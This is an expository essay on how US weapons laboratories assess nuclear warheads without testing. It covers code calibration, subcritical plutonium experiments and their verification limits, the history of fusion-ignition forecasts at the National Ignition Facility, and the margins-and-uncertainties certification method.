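The JASON review *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) reported that the laboratories' better understanding of the physics had "reduced a principal 'knob' factor in weapons design". The panel wanted the laboratories to bring the uncertainty in that knob below about 5 percent under all conditions, but did not say publicly which knob it was.

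The fullest public account of such a repair concerns what Livermore calls the energy balance problem. According to Miller, it dates from the 1960s, when the laboratory developed its first two-dimensional codes for the flow of radiation and hot material. When designers used these codes to analyze real tests, the tests appeared to violate the law of conservation of energy. Since no real explosion can do that, the designers had to be modeling or interpreting the tests incorrectly. The problem became more pressing after 1992, when they could no longer validate their codes with new tests.

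In 2009 the physicist Omar Hurricane received a government award for work on what the DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009* calls a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did not name the anomaly because the details were classified, but it was probably the energy balance problem. In the laboratory's *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009), Miller recalls working on the anomaly nearly thirty years earlier and says the search for a physics-based model had failed for years. Elsewhere, the laboratory lists the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon among its achievements.

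Hurricane said many people had contributed over about a decade. They had to identify the physical processes involved, build computational tools that could make predictions about them, and then run experiments to check the theory. He compared this to the study of gravity, where scientists had to realize that gravity holds the planets in their orbits, then calculate those orbits and compare them with what astronomers saw. Goodwin, who then ran Livermore's weapons program, said the result was a physics-based model that could predict warhead performance "across a wide range of stockpile regimes".

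Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the theory and data remain secret and Miller and Goodwin were leaders of the laboratory that solved the problem. Still, a designer could have closed the energy gap in any one test by turning a knob, whereas Miller and Goodwin describe a theory that correctly predicted separate experiments, which is much less likely to be right by accident. That knob may also be the one JASON said had shrunk. The dates fit, but the public record does not confirm it.

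### What the codes still could not do

Solving one problem did not make the codes complete. In the year of Hurricane's award, the National Academies committee listed five things that limited how accurately they could simulate a warhead:

1. They left out some physical processes altogether. Scientists already suspected that some of these were important, and there might be others that nobody had recognized.
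2. They represented some other processes only crudely.
3. Even the most advanced computers lacked the memory and speed to run the best physics models with cells small enough for the result to settle.
4. Scientists did not know the input data, such as the properties of materials, with perfect precision.
5. They had only limited experimental data for judging the results.

Faster computers directly help with only the third of these, but they can reveal how serious the others are. Bernstein and colleagues write that progress in computing, especially for national security, had exposed significant and sometimes dramatic deficiencies in the country's nuclear databases. Theory cannot easily fill such gaps. For most nuclei, physicists could not predict even the energy of the first excited state to within 20 percent, so they had to measure it.

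The committee also questioned how the laboratories estimated the effect of uncertain inputs, which was to run a code many times with slightly different inputs and record how much the output changed. This works only if the code responds to those changes as a real weapon would, and the committee remarked that people often assumed, without saying so, that an imperfect code was "somehow good" at this. The assumption fails for the straight-line code, which calculates that the output always rises by 10 for each unit of x. That rate is correct at x = 5, but the true rate at x = 10 is 20. At x = 10, where their prediction was already wrong, the designers would therefore also underestimate their uncertainty by half.

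The committee wrote that it was unclear how to measure a new problem's distance from past experience, or the likelihood that the code's next error will resemble its earlier ones. This is the main difficulty, and more successful comparisons with experiments would not remove it. In the example, 10 is clearly a long way from 4 and 6, but there is no such scale for a weapon with older plutonium, a remade part and slightly different materials. Designers have to judge whether it is close enough to the weapons that were tested, and the committee said they could not do this "without heavy reliance upon expert judgment".

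Chaos may also limit what any code can predict. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. Eardley and colleagues wrote that nobody knows how far this applies to nuclear weapons, because the United States never ran a long series of identical tests. Designers can look for chaos in their codes by changing the inputs very slightly and seeing whether the results diverge. Eardley and colleagues were told that such divergence is a good indicator that a simulated weapon is approaching a cliff, where a small change causes a large loss of performance. But they noted that simulations begin to break down near cliffs, so the codes are least dependable for the weapons closest to failing.

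### What has improved since

Miller's 2025 assessment gives the most detailed public account of later progress. Miller writes that designers once adjusted a code separately for each test but now validate a simulation against all the tests of a broad category of warheads at once, often without significant changes in calibration. One such category is warheads that use insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident. Scientists have explained many of the old anomalies and removed large adjustments from the codes.

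If this is right, it is better evidence than a close match to any one test. Designers with four adjustable parameters can almost always find values that reproduce a single measured yield. If the same values match fifty different tests, tuning alone is much harder to accept as the explanation. The codes must still extrapolate to older weapons, though, because all fifty tests used weapons that were new or nearly new by today's standards. In 2019 JASON was still concerned that the codes might not be valid for aged pits.

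Miller also concedes that no single simulation approach can yet describe the whole archive of tests. A code that has to treat different families of weapons differently is still missing something that distinguishes them. Miller helped create the stewardship program, so this is an insider's account of its success. The admission is easier to accept because it counts against Miller's own case.

The laboratories have trusted the codes enough to act on them. Hot Air's *How supercomputers saved America's nuclear weapons* (2011), a blog's version of a news story, quotes Goodwin on a simulation which showed that one weapon would "fail catastrophically" at a certain point on its way from the stockpile to the target. After an investigation, the laboratory concluded that the military had to change how it handled the weapon. The case shows that the codes can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, though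 not that the prediction was correct, since no one was going to fire the weapon to check. Changing the handling was still probably a sensible precaution, because a false alarm would have done far less harm than a real failure.

The people who use the codes are changing too. Webster described a deliberate shift from "test experience" to "code experience", and expected everyone who had designed and run underground tests to have retired by 2025. Some senior designers had already told JASON in 2004 that their younger colleagues were turning toward simulations and away from understanding the test data, and had warned against letting QMU become a tool driven by simulations.

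In most primaries, a small amount of fusion gas boosts the yield, and this phase of the explosion has remained especially hard to predict. In 2012 Webster called predicting it accurately a continuing "scientific challenge". A national research effort was due to produce valuable results by 2020, but Webster thought it unlikely to settle every question. Laser experiments can create some of the same conditions, but only in a tiny capsule. To apply the results to a weapon, scientists need models that are accurate at both sizes, and they have no new full-scale measurements to check them against.

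## Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

The laboratories still collect new measurements, but each one covers only part of an explosion. Since 1992 they have reproduced the parts they can in separate experiments and used the codes to calculate how the parts would behave together. A nuclear test used to show this directly. In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), the Los Alamos engineer Joseph Martz calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut", because scientists could see whether a weapon worked without understanding every detail.

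In a primary, conventional explosives compress the pit until a chain reaction can grow in it. Reproducing that process exactly would cause a nuclear explosion, so experimenters must change something and then work out how much difference the change makes.

### Full-size implosions without plutonium

At Los Alamos, scientists use the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) to take X-ray images of full-size mock primaries as explosives compress them. "Hydrodynamic" refers to the way metal flows like a liquid under the pressure of the explosives. Two accelerators, set at right angles, produce the X-rays, so the scientists can see the implosion from two directions. They then compare its shape and timing with a computer simulation's predictions.

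The mock primary contains a substitute for plutonium. DARHT stands above ground, and GAO reported in 2023 that NNSA cannot safely use plutonium there. The substitutes imitate some of plutonium's properties imperfectly, and scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore told GAO that this limits the questions they can answer. For example, a metal may be about as dense as plutonium but melt at a different pressure. DARHT is therefore good at revealing faults in the explosives or in how the parts fit together, but poor at revealing faults in the plutonium.

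### Plutonium without an implosion

Scientists at the Nevada National Security Site use a gas gun called JASPER to study real plutonium in very small amounts. They fire a projectile at several kilometers per second into a plutonium target, which sends a shock wave through the metal, and they measure the speeds involved.

Those speeds are enough to calculate how much the shock compressed the metal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shock travels at 5 kilometers per second and pushes the metal behind it forward at 1 kilometer per second. In one second, the shock would pass through 5 kilometers of metal and squeeze it into 4, making it 25 percent denser. Conservation of momentum gives the pressure in a similar way. Neither calculation relies on a theory of how plutonium behaves, so each shot adds a dependable point to the tables of material behavior that the codes use.

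But the measured points cover a limited set of conditions. A single flat shock heats and compresses metal differently from an implosion, which squeezes it from all sides over a longer time. The codes have to estimate the states between and beyond the measured ones.

### A chain reaction that dies out

Subcritical experiments combine real plutonium with high explosives. Some compress the plutonium in an implosion, and others use flat pieces. They don't cause a nuclear explosion because the chain reaction in the plutonium always shrinks.

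When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases about three neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or get absorbed without causing a fission. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. If it is 0.9, one starting neutron leads to 0.9 neutrons on average in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on. The total is

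1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

So one starting neutron leads to about ten neutrons in total before the reaction dies out. A thousand would lead to about ten thousand, and the reaction would still die out.

| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 10 generations | After 50 generations | Total from one starting neutron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
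| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 100 |
| 1 (critical) | 1 | 1 | keeps growing steadily |
| 1.1 (supercritical) | 2.6 | 117 | keeps growing faster and faster |

Compressing plutonium raises the factor, because neutrons become more likely to hit a nucleus before they escape. The factor rises above 1 in a working primary but must stay below 1 throughout a subcritical experiment, so designers choose the amounts and arrangement of plutonium and explosive to keep it there.

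Before they fire, the laboratories have to be sure that the device will remain subcritical. Each experiment needs a written evaluation showing this for both normal and abnormal conditions, according to the *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026) by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a federal body that independently reviews safety at weapons sites. The laboratories thus depend on calculation even to establish that an experiment is safe to run, although here they can leave a wide margin.

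### The laboratory under the Nevada desert

The experiments take place about 1,000 feet underground in the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE), which was called U1a until 2024. According to a Nevada National Security Site fact sheet, it is the only place in the country where scientists can do such experiments with the quantities of plutonium relevant to weapons.

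Gibson recounts that workers drilled the site's first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that never took place. The laboratories conducted a nuclear test there in 1990, and after the moratorium Ron Cosimi, a former test director, suggested reusing the site. In the early subcritical experiments, each shot used up a chamber in the rock, which crews then sealed with grout. Crews now fire the device inside a steel vessel in a reusable room, then entomb the vessel at the end of a tunnel. The tunnels extend for nearly two miles.

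Since 2003, a pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus has taken images of the moving plutonium. A typical experiment has about ten diagnostic systems and several hundred channels of data, according to *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025). The test director of one series had been preparing for it since 2018, although the part of the experiment that matters lasts a few microseconds.

Candace Joggerst, who designs primaries at Los Alamos, told Gibson that nothing except a subcritical experiment can "push the plutonium in the way a nuclear detonation would". This is true of the push from the explosives, but no subcritical experiment reaches the next stage of a nuclear explosion, when the chain reaction releases enough energy to heat the plutonium and blow it apart.

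The first subcritical experiment, Rebound, took place in July 1997. GAO counted 33 by August 2023, and the 34th followed on 14 May 2024 (Kimball, 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*). The average is about five every four years.

The 34th appears to be the latest that NNSA had announced by December 2026. It was the first of three in Livermore's Nimble series and came two years late. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported that the laboratory had planned to fire it in spring 2022 and the last of the three in fiscal year 2026. Los Alamos planned to start a separate series of five in early 2026. Los Alamos approved a steel vessel for an upcoming experiment on 3 February, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026), but there seems to have been no public announcement that the experiment took place.

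### What outsiders learn from them

NNSA publishes very little about the results. After the May 2024 experiment, it said the data would improve its modeling and simulation. It said Pollux, the 27th experiment, had produced more data than all the earlier ones combined, partly because of a new diagnostic tool that Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions. Chris Frankle, who coordinates diagnostics for the new Los Alamos series, told Gibson that the team's "track record is very good at returning data".

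These are claims about how well the instruments worked. A skeptical reader would want to know what the designers predicted before each shot, how large an error they expected, and how far off they were. An experiment could succeed in NNSA's terms and still show that the codes were wrong, which would make it more useful. The laboratories presumably keep such comparisons, but they are classified, so the public can learn almost nothing about the accuracy of the codes from thirty-four announced successes.

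### Scorpius and Zeus

The laboratories complain that these experiments don't let them see enough of the implosion. In 2014 they said they needed better measurements of plutonium late in the implosion, when its pressure and density are high. New pits and safer explosives would make the weapons differ even more from the designs in the old test data.

Cygnus cannot take the necessary pictures because its X-rays have too little energy to get through enough metal. If one layer of metal stops half of the X-rays, ten such layers let through only about one in a thousand. DARHT produces more energetic X-rays, which get through more easily, but experiments there cannot use plutonium.

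Scorpius is meant to provide both. The 400-foot accelerator will produce four pulses of electrons and convert them to X-rays, which will capture four images of plutonium in quick succession as it implodes underground. Scientists at Los Alamos say it will let them test full weapon assemblies. Those assemblies cannot be identical to a working primary, because the experimenters have to keep the chain reaction from growing.

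The project is late and over budget. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) puts the estimated cost at about $2.2 billion, up from $1.8 billion, and the completion date at January 2033 instead of May 2030. The original budget left out some necessary work, such as integration and testing, and equipment prices rose. NNSA also asked for $125 million less for the project in fiscal year 2025 to pay for other priorities. The tunnels, utilities and control rooms are a separate project, whose budget has risen from $560 million to $830 million and whose completion date has moved from December 2026 to November 2029. Together the two projects come to about $3 billion.

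NNSA faced a small version of its own testing problem with Scorpius. The Department of Energy normally requires a project this expensive to bring its critical technologies to an advanced stage of readiness before the department approves the budget. NNSA exempted Scorpius because reaching that stage essentially required building the whole accelerator. The project's engineers are assembling a shorter version above ground to test the main components first.

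The delay matters because NNSA had told Congress that it needed data from the new instruments to complete its assessments of the W87-1, a replacement for an aging missile warhead. In 2023, NNSA planned to start taking the X-ray images in 2030. Unless the warhead is delayed too, the laboratories may have to assess it with less evidence than NNSA said was needed.

A second instrument, Zeus, will measure the chain reaction. In a nuclear test, the growing reaction gave off enough gamma rays for detectors to follow it. A subcritical experiment gives off too few, so Zeus will send a burst of neutrons into the plutonium and record the gamma rays as the reaction fades. If the signal fell to 35 percent of its initial strength over ten generations, for example, the multiplication factor would be about 0.9.

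This should be a more demanding test of the codes than a picture, because the total number of neutrons is very sensitive to the factor. Raising the factor by 10 percent, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total by ten. A code could therefore predict the shape of the implosion well and still get the reaction badly wrong.

Zeus is late as well. GAO found that the designers had changed the instrument without checking that it would still fit in the tunnel, which was too narrow, and that the mistake delayed the project by about two years. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) gives a planned start in spring 2028. Four of the five experiments in the new Los Alamos series depend on Zeus.

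### What no experiment joins together

Even when both instruments work, they will leave a large part of the explosion unmeasured:

| Source of evidence | What it shares with a real explosion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DARHT | Full-size implosion driven by explosives | Plutonium and its chain reaction |
| JASPER | Real plutonium under high pressure | Explosives, implosion and chain reaction |
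| Subcritical experiments | Plutonium compressed by explosives | A growing chain reaction and the energy it releases |
| Laser fusion | Fusion at extreme temperature and pressure | The size of a weapon, and the primary that drives it |
| Archived nuclear tests | All the stages at full energy | Aged and remade parts, and detailed measurements |

No experiment since 1992 has combined all the stages of a weapon at full energy. Scientists can measure imploding plutonium until just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they can study fusion in a tiny capsule. They have no new measurements of a full-size primary releasing its energy, or of that energy setting off a secondary. For those steps they rely on computer codes and data from the old tests.

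Small errors in the separate parts can compound when a code joins the parts together. If an explosion had four steps, each multiplying the output of the one before, and a code overestimated each step by 5 percent, its final answer would be 1.05⁴ times the true value, or about 22 percent too high. The errors in this example grow in proportion, but in a weapon a small shortfall in one stage can make the next stage fail altogether.

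The W80 failed in roughly this way in the cold, and the non-nuclear experiments of its time had not revealed the problem. Today's experiments are much better and might well have detected a fault in the implosion, but they would have been less likely to detect one that appeared only after the chain reaction had begun to grow. It is not clear from the public record which kind of fault the W80 had.

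### What "zero yield" means

The test ban treaty bans all nuclear explosions but does not define the term. The United States counts any experiment with a supercritical chain reaction as a nuclear explosion, however little energy it releases, so it considers subcritical experiments legal. This interpretation is known as the zero-yield standard.

"Zero yield" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since plutonium nuclei do split in a subcritical experiment. If a burst supplies a trillion neutrons and the multiplication factor is 0.9, the total will be ten trillion neutrons, nine trillion of them from fission. At three neutrons per fission, that makes three trillion fissions, which release about 100 joules. This is the energy of roughly 0.02 grams of TNT, a tiny fraction of the energy released by the explosives that drive the experiment.

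A forbidden experiment can be almost as small as a permitted one. In 1960 and 1961, during an earlier pause in testing, Los Alamos carried out "hydronuclear" experiments, in which the chain reaction grew briefly but released less energy than a pound of TNT. The zero-yield standard would ban them today. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons of TNT, about two million times as large. It often detects much smaller ones, but it has no realistic chance of detecting a nuclear release weaker than the conventional explosion around it.

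Better detectors help more with larger hidden tests. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The work concerned "decoupled" explosions, which produce weaker seismic signals (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). The United States has accused China of conducting such a test in 2020, which China denies. Neither seismometers nor satellites can distinguish between a multiplication factor that peaked at 0.99 in a steel vessel and one that peaked at 1.01.

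Someone would have to take measurements close to the experiment. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, offered to work with other countries on a system for observing one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. That November, the site's staff showed nongovernmental experts around the underground laboratory and answered questions about Cygnus. A tour can build trust and show what the equipment is for, but it can't show visitors how a reaction behaved in an experiment they did not measure.

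Even with a detector beside the vessel, inspectors could not tell from the number of fissions alone whether a reaction was legal. They might work out that number by counting the radioactive fission products left after a shot, but they would also need to know how many neutrons started the reaction. For example, in an illegal experiment with a factor of 1.1, one starting neutron leads to about 1,300 over fifty generations, while in a legal one with a factor of 0.9, a thousand starting neutrons lead to 10,000.

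They could avoid this by recording whether the radiation grew or faded during the shot. But this is close to what Zeus is meant to measure, and a foreign inspector would learn something about the weapon from the exact rate. A sealed instrument could solve this by reporting only whether the reaction had stayed subcritical. Both countries would then have to trust the instrument, which is hard but probably easier than trusting each other's word.

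At home, access has been getting worse. DNFSB's staff reported in spring 2026 that the Nevada field office was increasingly denying them information, under a memorandum senior Department of Energy officials had issued in March. In July, ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reported that the board had suspended many of its routine reports. The board oversees safety, not treaty compliance, but its monthly reports from Nevada had been one of the few independent sources on what the laboratory was preparing to fire.

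## Fusion ignition as a public test of the codes

Outsiders can't check the laboratories' predictions about weapons, but they can check closely related predictions about the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore that compresses tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Before NIF's main campaign of 2009 to 2012, scientists used simulation codes to predict whether the fuel would ignite, which had never happened in a laboratory. They published their forecasts, and the results also became public.

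*The National Ignition Facility*, a 2001 Livermore paper by Moses, describes NIF as a test bed for stewardship that would reach temperatures near 100 million degrees and pressures of 100 billion atmospheres. Such conditions otherwise exist only inside stars and nuclear explosions. The codes therefore had to predict what would happen under conditions that no laboratory had reached.

### Why ignition resembles a cliff

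NIF's 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its walls, which give off X-rays. The cylinder holds a capsule containing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil drives the rest inward. If the implosion makes the deuterium and tritium hot and dense enough, their nuclei fuse and release energy.

About a fifth of that energy goes to helium nuclei, which can stop in the fuel and heat it, and hotter fuel fuses faster. The energy adds up as neutrons do in a subcritical experiment. If each unit of fusion energy heated the fuel enough to produce another 0.8 units, the total would be five times what compression alone would have produced. At 0.95 units, the total would be twenty times the compression-only amount, and above 1 the burn would keep growing until the fuel flew apart. A shot that falls slightly short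 can therefore produce very little energy, much as a small shortfall can make a weapon fail.

NIF scientists usually say a shot has ignited if it releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. *Planning for the National Ignition Campaign on NIF* (Lindl, 2008) gave a formula for a target's margin, defined here as a ratio that had to exceed 1. The ratio rose with nearly the sixth power of the implosion's speed, so an implosion 10 percent slower than planned would reduce it by almost half if nothing else changed.

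### What Livermore expected

In 2008, Lindl, NIF's chief scientist, predicted that a laser pulse of 1.22 megajoules (MJ) would produce a ratio above 1 and a yield of more than 1 MJ in 2010. In *The National Ignition Campaign*, Lindl (2009) expected an igniting shot to release about 5 × 10¹⁸ neutrons. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and 2.8 trillionths of a joule, so the yield would be about 14 MJ. A 2007 talk, *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, had put the yield at about 20 MJ. The talk justified trusting the codes by citing more than thirty years of experiments on smaller lasers.

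Livermore also rehearsed the campaign in simulation. A "red team" altered the standard physics model, rolling dice to decide how far to move each uncertain quantity. Most of these quantities had an assumed uncertainty of 10 to 20 percent. With the altered physics, the simulated target failed to ignite. A "blue team", which did not know what had changed, then ordered simulated experiments, compared the results with its own predictions and adjusted the laser. The blue team achieved the precision that ignition was thought to require.

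The rehearsal was sensible practice, and it showed that the team could correct for the kinds of errors it had imagined. But the red team's version of reality was also a simulation, so any process the code left out was missing from both sides of the exercise. The dice could only produce errors about as large as the designers already thought possible.

The margin formula had a similar weakness. Scientists used it to project the probability of ignition, but it was "normalized to simulations" (Haan 2009, *NIF ignition target requirements, margins, and uncertainties*). If the simulations were too optimistic, the margins and probabilities would be as well.

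Outside reviewers had been more cautious. In *NIF Ignition*, a JASON panel led by Hammer and Bildsten (2005) accepted that tests in Nevada had shown high fusion gains to be feasible in principle, but judged that success in the first attempts in 2010, "while possible, is unlikely", because the margins were thin, many settings might need precise tuning, and new experimental regimes usually bring unanticipated problems. The panel had no better code than Livermore, and got the forecast right mostly by taking seriously how far the experiment would go beyond existing data.

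### How far the shots fell short

In 2011 the shots released less than a thousandth of a megajoule, compared with the 14 MJ that Lindl had expected from ignition. This gap exaggerates how wrong the physics was, because yield rises steeply near the ignition threshold. Livermore also tracked progress with a measure based on the fuel's density and neutron count. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) defines a value of 1 as a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1 MJ. By mid-2012, the best value was about 0.1.

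*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarizes outside experts' opinions for NNSA. The reviewers found that the laser and its instruments had worked very well. The codes had predicted that the targets would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially, but the targets did neither. The reviewers thought the codes had become "of limited utility" for choosing the next experiments, and called this the most important problem to address.

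They suspected several causes:

- Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than the codes predicted, so the implosion was too slow.
- Capsule material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. This began at a lower implosion speed than predicted, and yields fell sharply once it did.
- The implosion was lopsided. The fuel reached 85 percent of the compression it needed by one measure, but only a third to a half of the pressure.

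The first of these had led designers to add a new adjustable factor. To make the codes match the capsule's motion, they multiplied the calculated X-ray flux by a number that changed during the shot, with corrections as large as 60 percent. Shortly before the review, better data on the capsule material reduced the correction to about 20 percent. So part of the discrepancy that designers had been correcting for came from an error in a table of material properties.

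The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. According to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012), Christopher Deeney, a senior NNSA official, acknowledged that the schedule had depended on the fusion codes being a good guide and that they had not been.

### From the failed campaign to ignition

Finding the causes took years. When scientists simulated the failed shots afterward in two dimensions, the codes still usually gave five to ten times the measured yield. Osolin (2015) reports in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* that by early 2015, simulations that included effects identified since the campaign had narrowed the gap significantly. This was progress, but the scientists already knew the measured yields when they ran the simulations.

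NNSA remained doubtful, writing in May 2016 that it was an open question whether NIF could ever ignite in its current configuration, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The doubt was reasonable. NIF eventually ignited with a more energetic laser pulse and different capsules, so its success doesn't show that the 2016 configuration would have worked.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Fusion energy ÷ laser energy |
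|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Best of 2018 | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 8 August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The jump in 2021 is consistent with being near a cliff. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported that the August shot released eight times as much energy as shots from that spring. The shot in December 2022 was the first to release more fusion energy than the laser delivered, though the laser drew about 300 MJ to produce its pulse.

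Results remain sensitive to small differences. The record of 8.6 MJ came from repeating a design that had earlier produced 5 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. In March 2026 the laboratory still listed 8.6 MJ as the record, well below the 14 MJ that Lindl expected in 2009 from an igniting shot.

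### Forecasting the 2022 shot

Before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore team estimated the chance that it would ignite. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* explains the approach, and Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, published the work in *Science*. In outline, it had four steps:

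1. The team ran a physics code many times with different flaws in the implosion, such as asymmetry or mixing. Digital Watch's *Scientists used AI model to anticipate fusion success ahead of experiment* puts the number at over 150,000 simulations.
2. It trained neural networks on the simulations, so that it could estimate the outcome of a new case quickly.
3. It used Bayesian statistics to infer which flaws best explained past shots. Repeated shots of one design showed how much the flaws varied from one attempt to the next.
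4. It applied the same range of flaws to the new design. This gave a range of possible yields, and the share of them above the laser energy was the chance of ignition.

The older method predicted how a target would perform if the code was right. The new one assumed that shots would go wrong in roughly the same ways as before, and tested whether the new design could tolerate those problems. The model gave the 2021 design a 17.3 percent chance of ignition and the 2022 design, which had a thicker capsule and higher laser energy, a 50.2 percent chance.

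The team showed this 50 percent figure to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The paper in *Science* gives a probability above 70 percent, which it also describes as a forecast made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports it as 74 percent. The 50 and 74 percent figures may come from different versions of the model. The 50 percent figure is safer to use because Livermore's account records when the leaders saw it, and Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, a summary of a later talk, also gives about 50 percent.

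One success is weak evidence that the predicted probability was right. Kelli Humbird, one of the team's physicists, conceded that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". If a model gives a 50 percent chance of ignition, neither success nor failure is strong evidence against it. Ignition was about three times as likely under a forecast of 50 percent as under one of 17 percent, but only about one and a half times as likely under a forecast of 74 percent as under one of 50 percent.

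The predicted energy was a slightly harder test of the codes. Livermore reports a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ, and the shot released 3.15 MJ. The projection presumably assumed ignition, since a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ puts the median forecast near 2.05 MJ, below that range.

A long run of forecasts would be much better evidence, but NIF makes only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. If the team correctly gave each of 24 shots a 70 percent chance of igniting, about 17 would ignite on average, but chance alone could easily make it 15 or 19. Distinguishing a good forecaster from a slightly overconfident one would take years, and the designs would change in that time.

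### How much the success repairs the failure

The early campaign is strong evidence that good codes can be badly wrong outside the range of their data, even when experts have compared them with decades of experiments. The uncertainty estimates were also wrong, which is arguably worse. Livermore knew its models were imperfect and had a formal way of allowing for this, but the allowance was too small.

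The same institutions were later able to find and correct their errors. They had instruments good enough to show where a shot had gone wrong, and they let outsiders criticize the work. Most importantly, they could change the target or the laser and fire again. Even with the $3.5 billion facility already built, it took about ten years from the end of the campaign to achieve the first ignition.

The 2022 forecast was a different task from the 2009 one, though. Modelers now had the results of many failed shots, including one that had come close to ignition, and the next design was a modest step from that one. In 2009 there was no such shot to start from. The 2022 forecast shows that codes corrected by experiment can predict the next experiment fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence that they could now predict a regime as unfamiliar as ignition was in 2009.

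### Why weapons are different

Deeney told Physics Today that the failed campaign raised no concern about the stockpile, because the laboratories could tie their weapons codes back to the many historic nuclear tests. This reply is good but limited. Designers assessing an old warhead start from a design that worked and ask what has changed, while the designers at NIF had never seen a capsule ignite in the laboratory.

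Conditions at NIF also differ from those in a weapon. A weapon contains no laser, so errors in calculating how laser light heats the metal cylinder have no direct counterpart in it. Laser Focus World's *NRC panel offers strategy for inertial fusion* reports that a National Research Council panel traced the discrepancies to models developed for thermonuclear weapons and scaled down to a tiny capsule. If the panel is right, a code could fail at NIF and still work for the weapons it was built to describe. NIF's limited laser energy also forced it to operate close to the ignition threshold, whereas JASON had found adequate margins in the stockpile in 1995.

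But these differences also limit how reassuring the later success can be. An early National Academies review expected NIF's conditions to be closer to a weapon's than any other facility's "in many respects", which implies that there are exceptions. A code that now predicts capsules well may rely on corrections that apply only to capsules. If a weapons code is seriously wrong under some condition that the old tests did not cover, the laboratories cannot discover the error by firing the real thing and seeing it fail, as they did at NIF.

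NIF can still test some of the physics that weapons codes depend on. In 2010, GAO reported that officials thought a failure to ignite would not immediately harm stewardship but could reduce confidence in the weapons data over time. Now that ignition works, the laboratories have begun to use it for stewardship. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) describes an igniting experiment led by Los Alamos, and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports the first experiment to use fusion yield for modernizing the stockpile. In February 2026, Brunton said that damage to the optics was forcing NIF to run under a temporary energy limit. In April, NNSA approved a project to raise the laser's energy further.

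## Comparing margins with uncertainties

A laboratory director who has to certify a weapon must judge whether it will work, using thousands of separate results from experiments and codes. In the 1990s the laboratories had no agreed method for doing this. Eardley and colleagues recalled that many outsiders saw the early science of stewardship as "a giant sandbox", with no clear connection to the problems of particular weapons. According to GAO, an advisory committee told NNSA in 2002 that the process for certifying weapons was ill defined and that the laboratories applied it unevenly.

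Livermore and Los Alamos began developing a common method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), in 2001, and Goodwin and Juzaitis set it out in a 2003 paper. But *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013) dates its first use to around 2000, when Livermore certified the refurbished W87 missile warhead.

The method adapts a habit of ordinary engineering. Someone who expects a bridge to carry 10 tons might build it to carry 20, because both the traffic and the strength of the steel could differ from the estimates. The laboratories apply this reasoning to each critical stage of a nuclear explosion, and designers also have to put a number on how wrong their estimates could be. They work in this order:

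1. Designers divide the weapon's operation into stages, separated by the critical events that must happen in turn.
2. Experts list the credible ways in which the weapon could fail. They call this the watch list.
3. For each item, they choose a quantity that they can measure or calculate, and they set a performance gate, which is the range in which that quantity must lie for the next stage to work.
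4. They estimate the margin (M), or how far the quantity lies from the threshold of failure at the edge of the gate. They also estimate the uncertainty (U), or how far wrong their figures for the quantity and the threshold might be.
5. They divide M by U. Where the ratio is low, the laboratory either widens the margin or does research to reduce the uncertainty.

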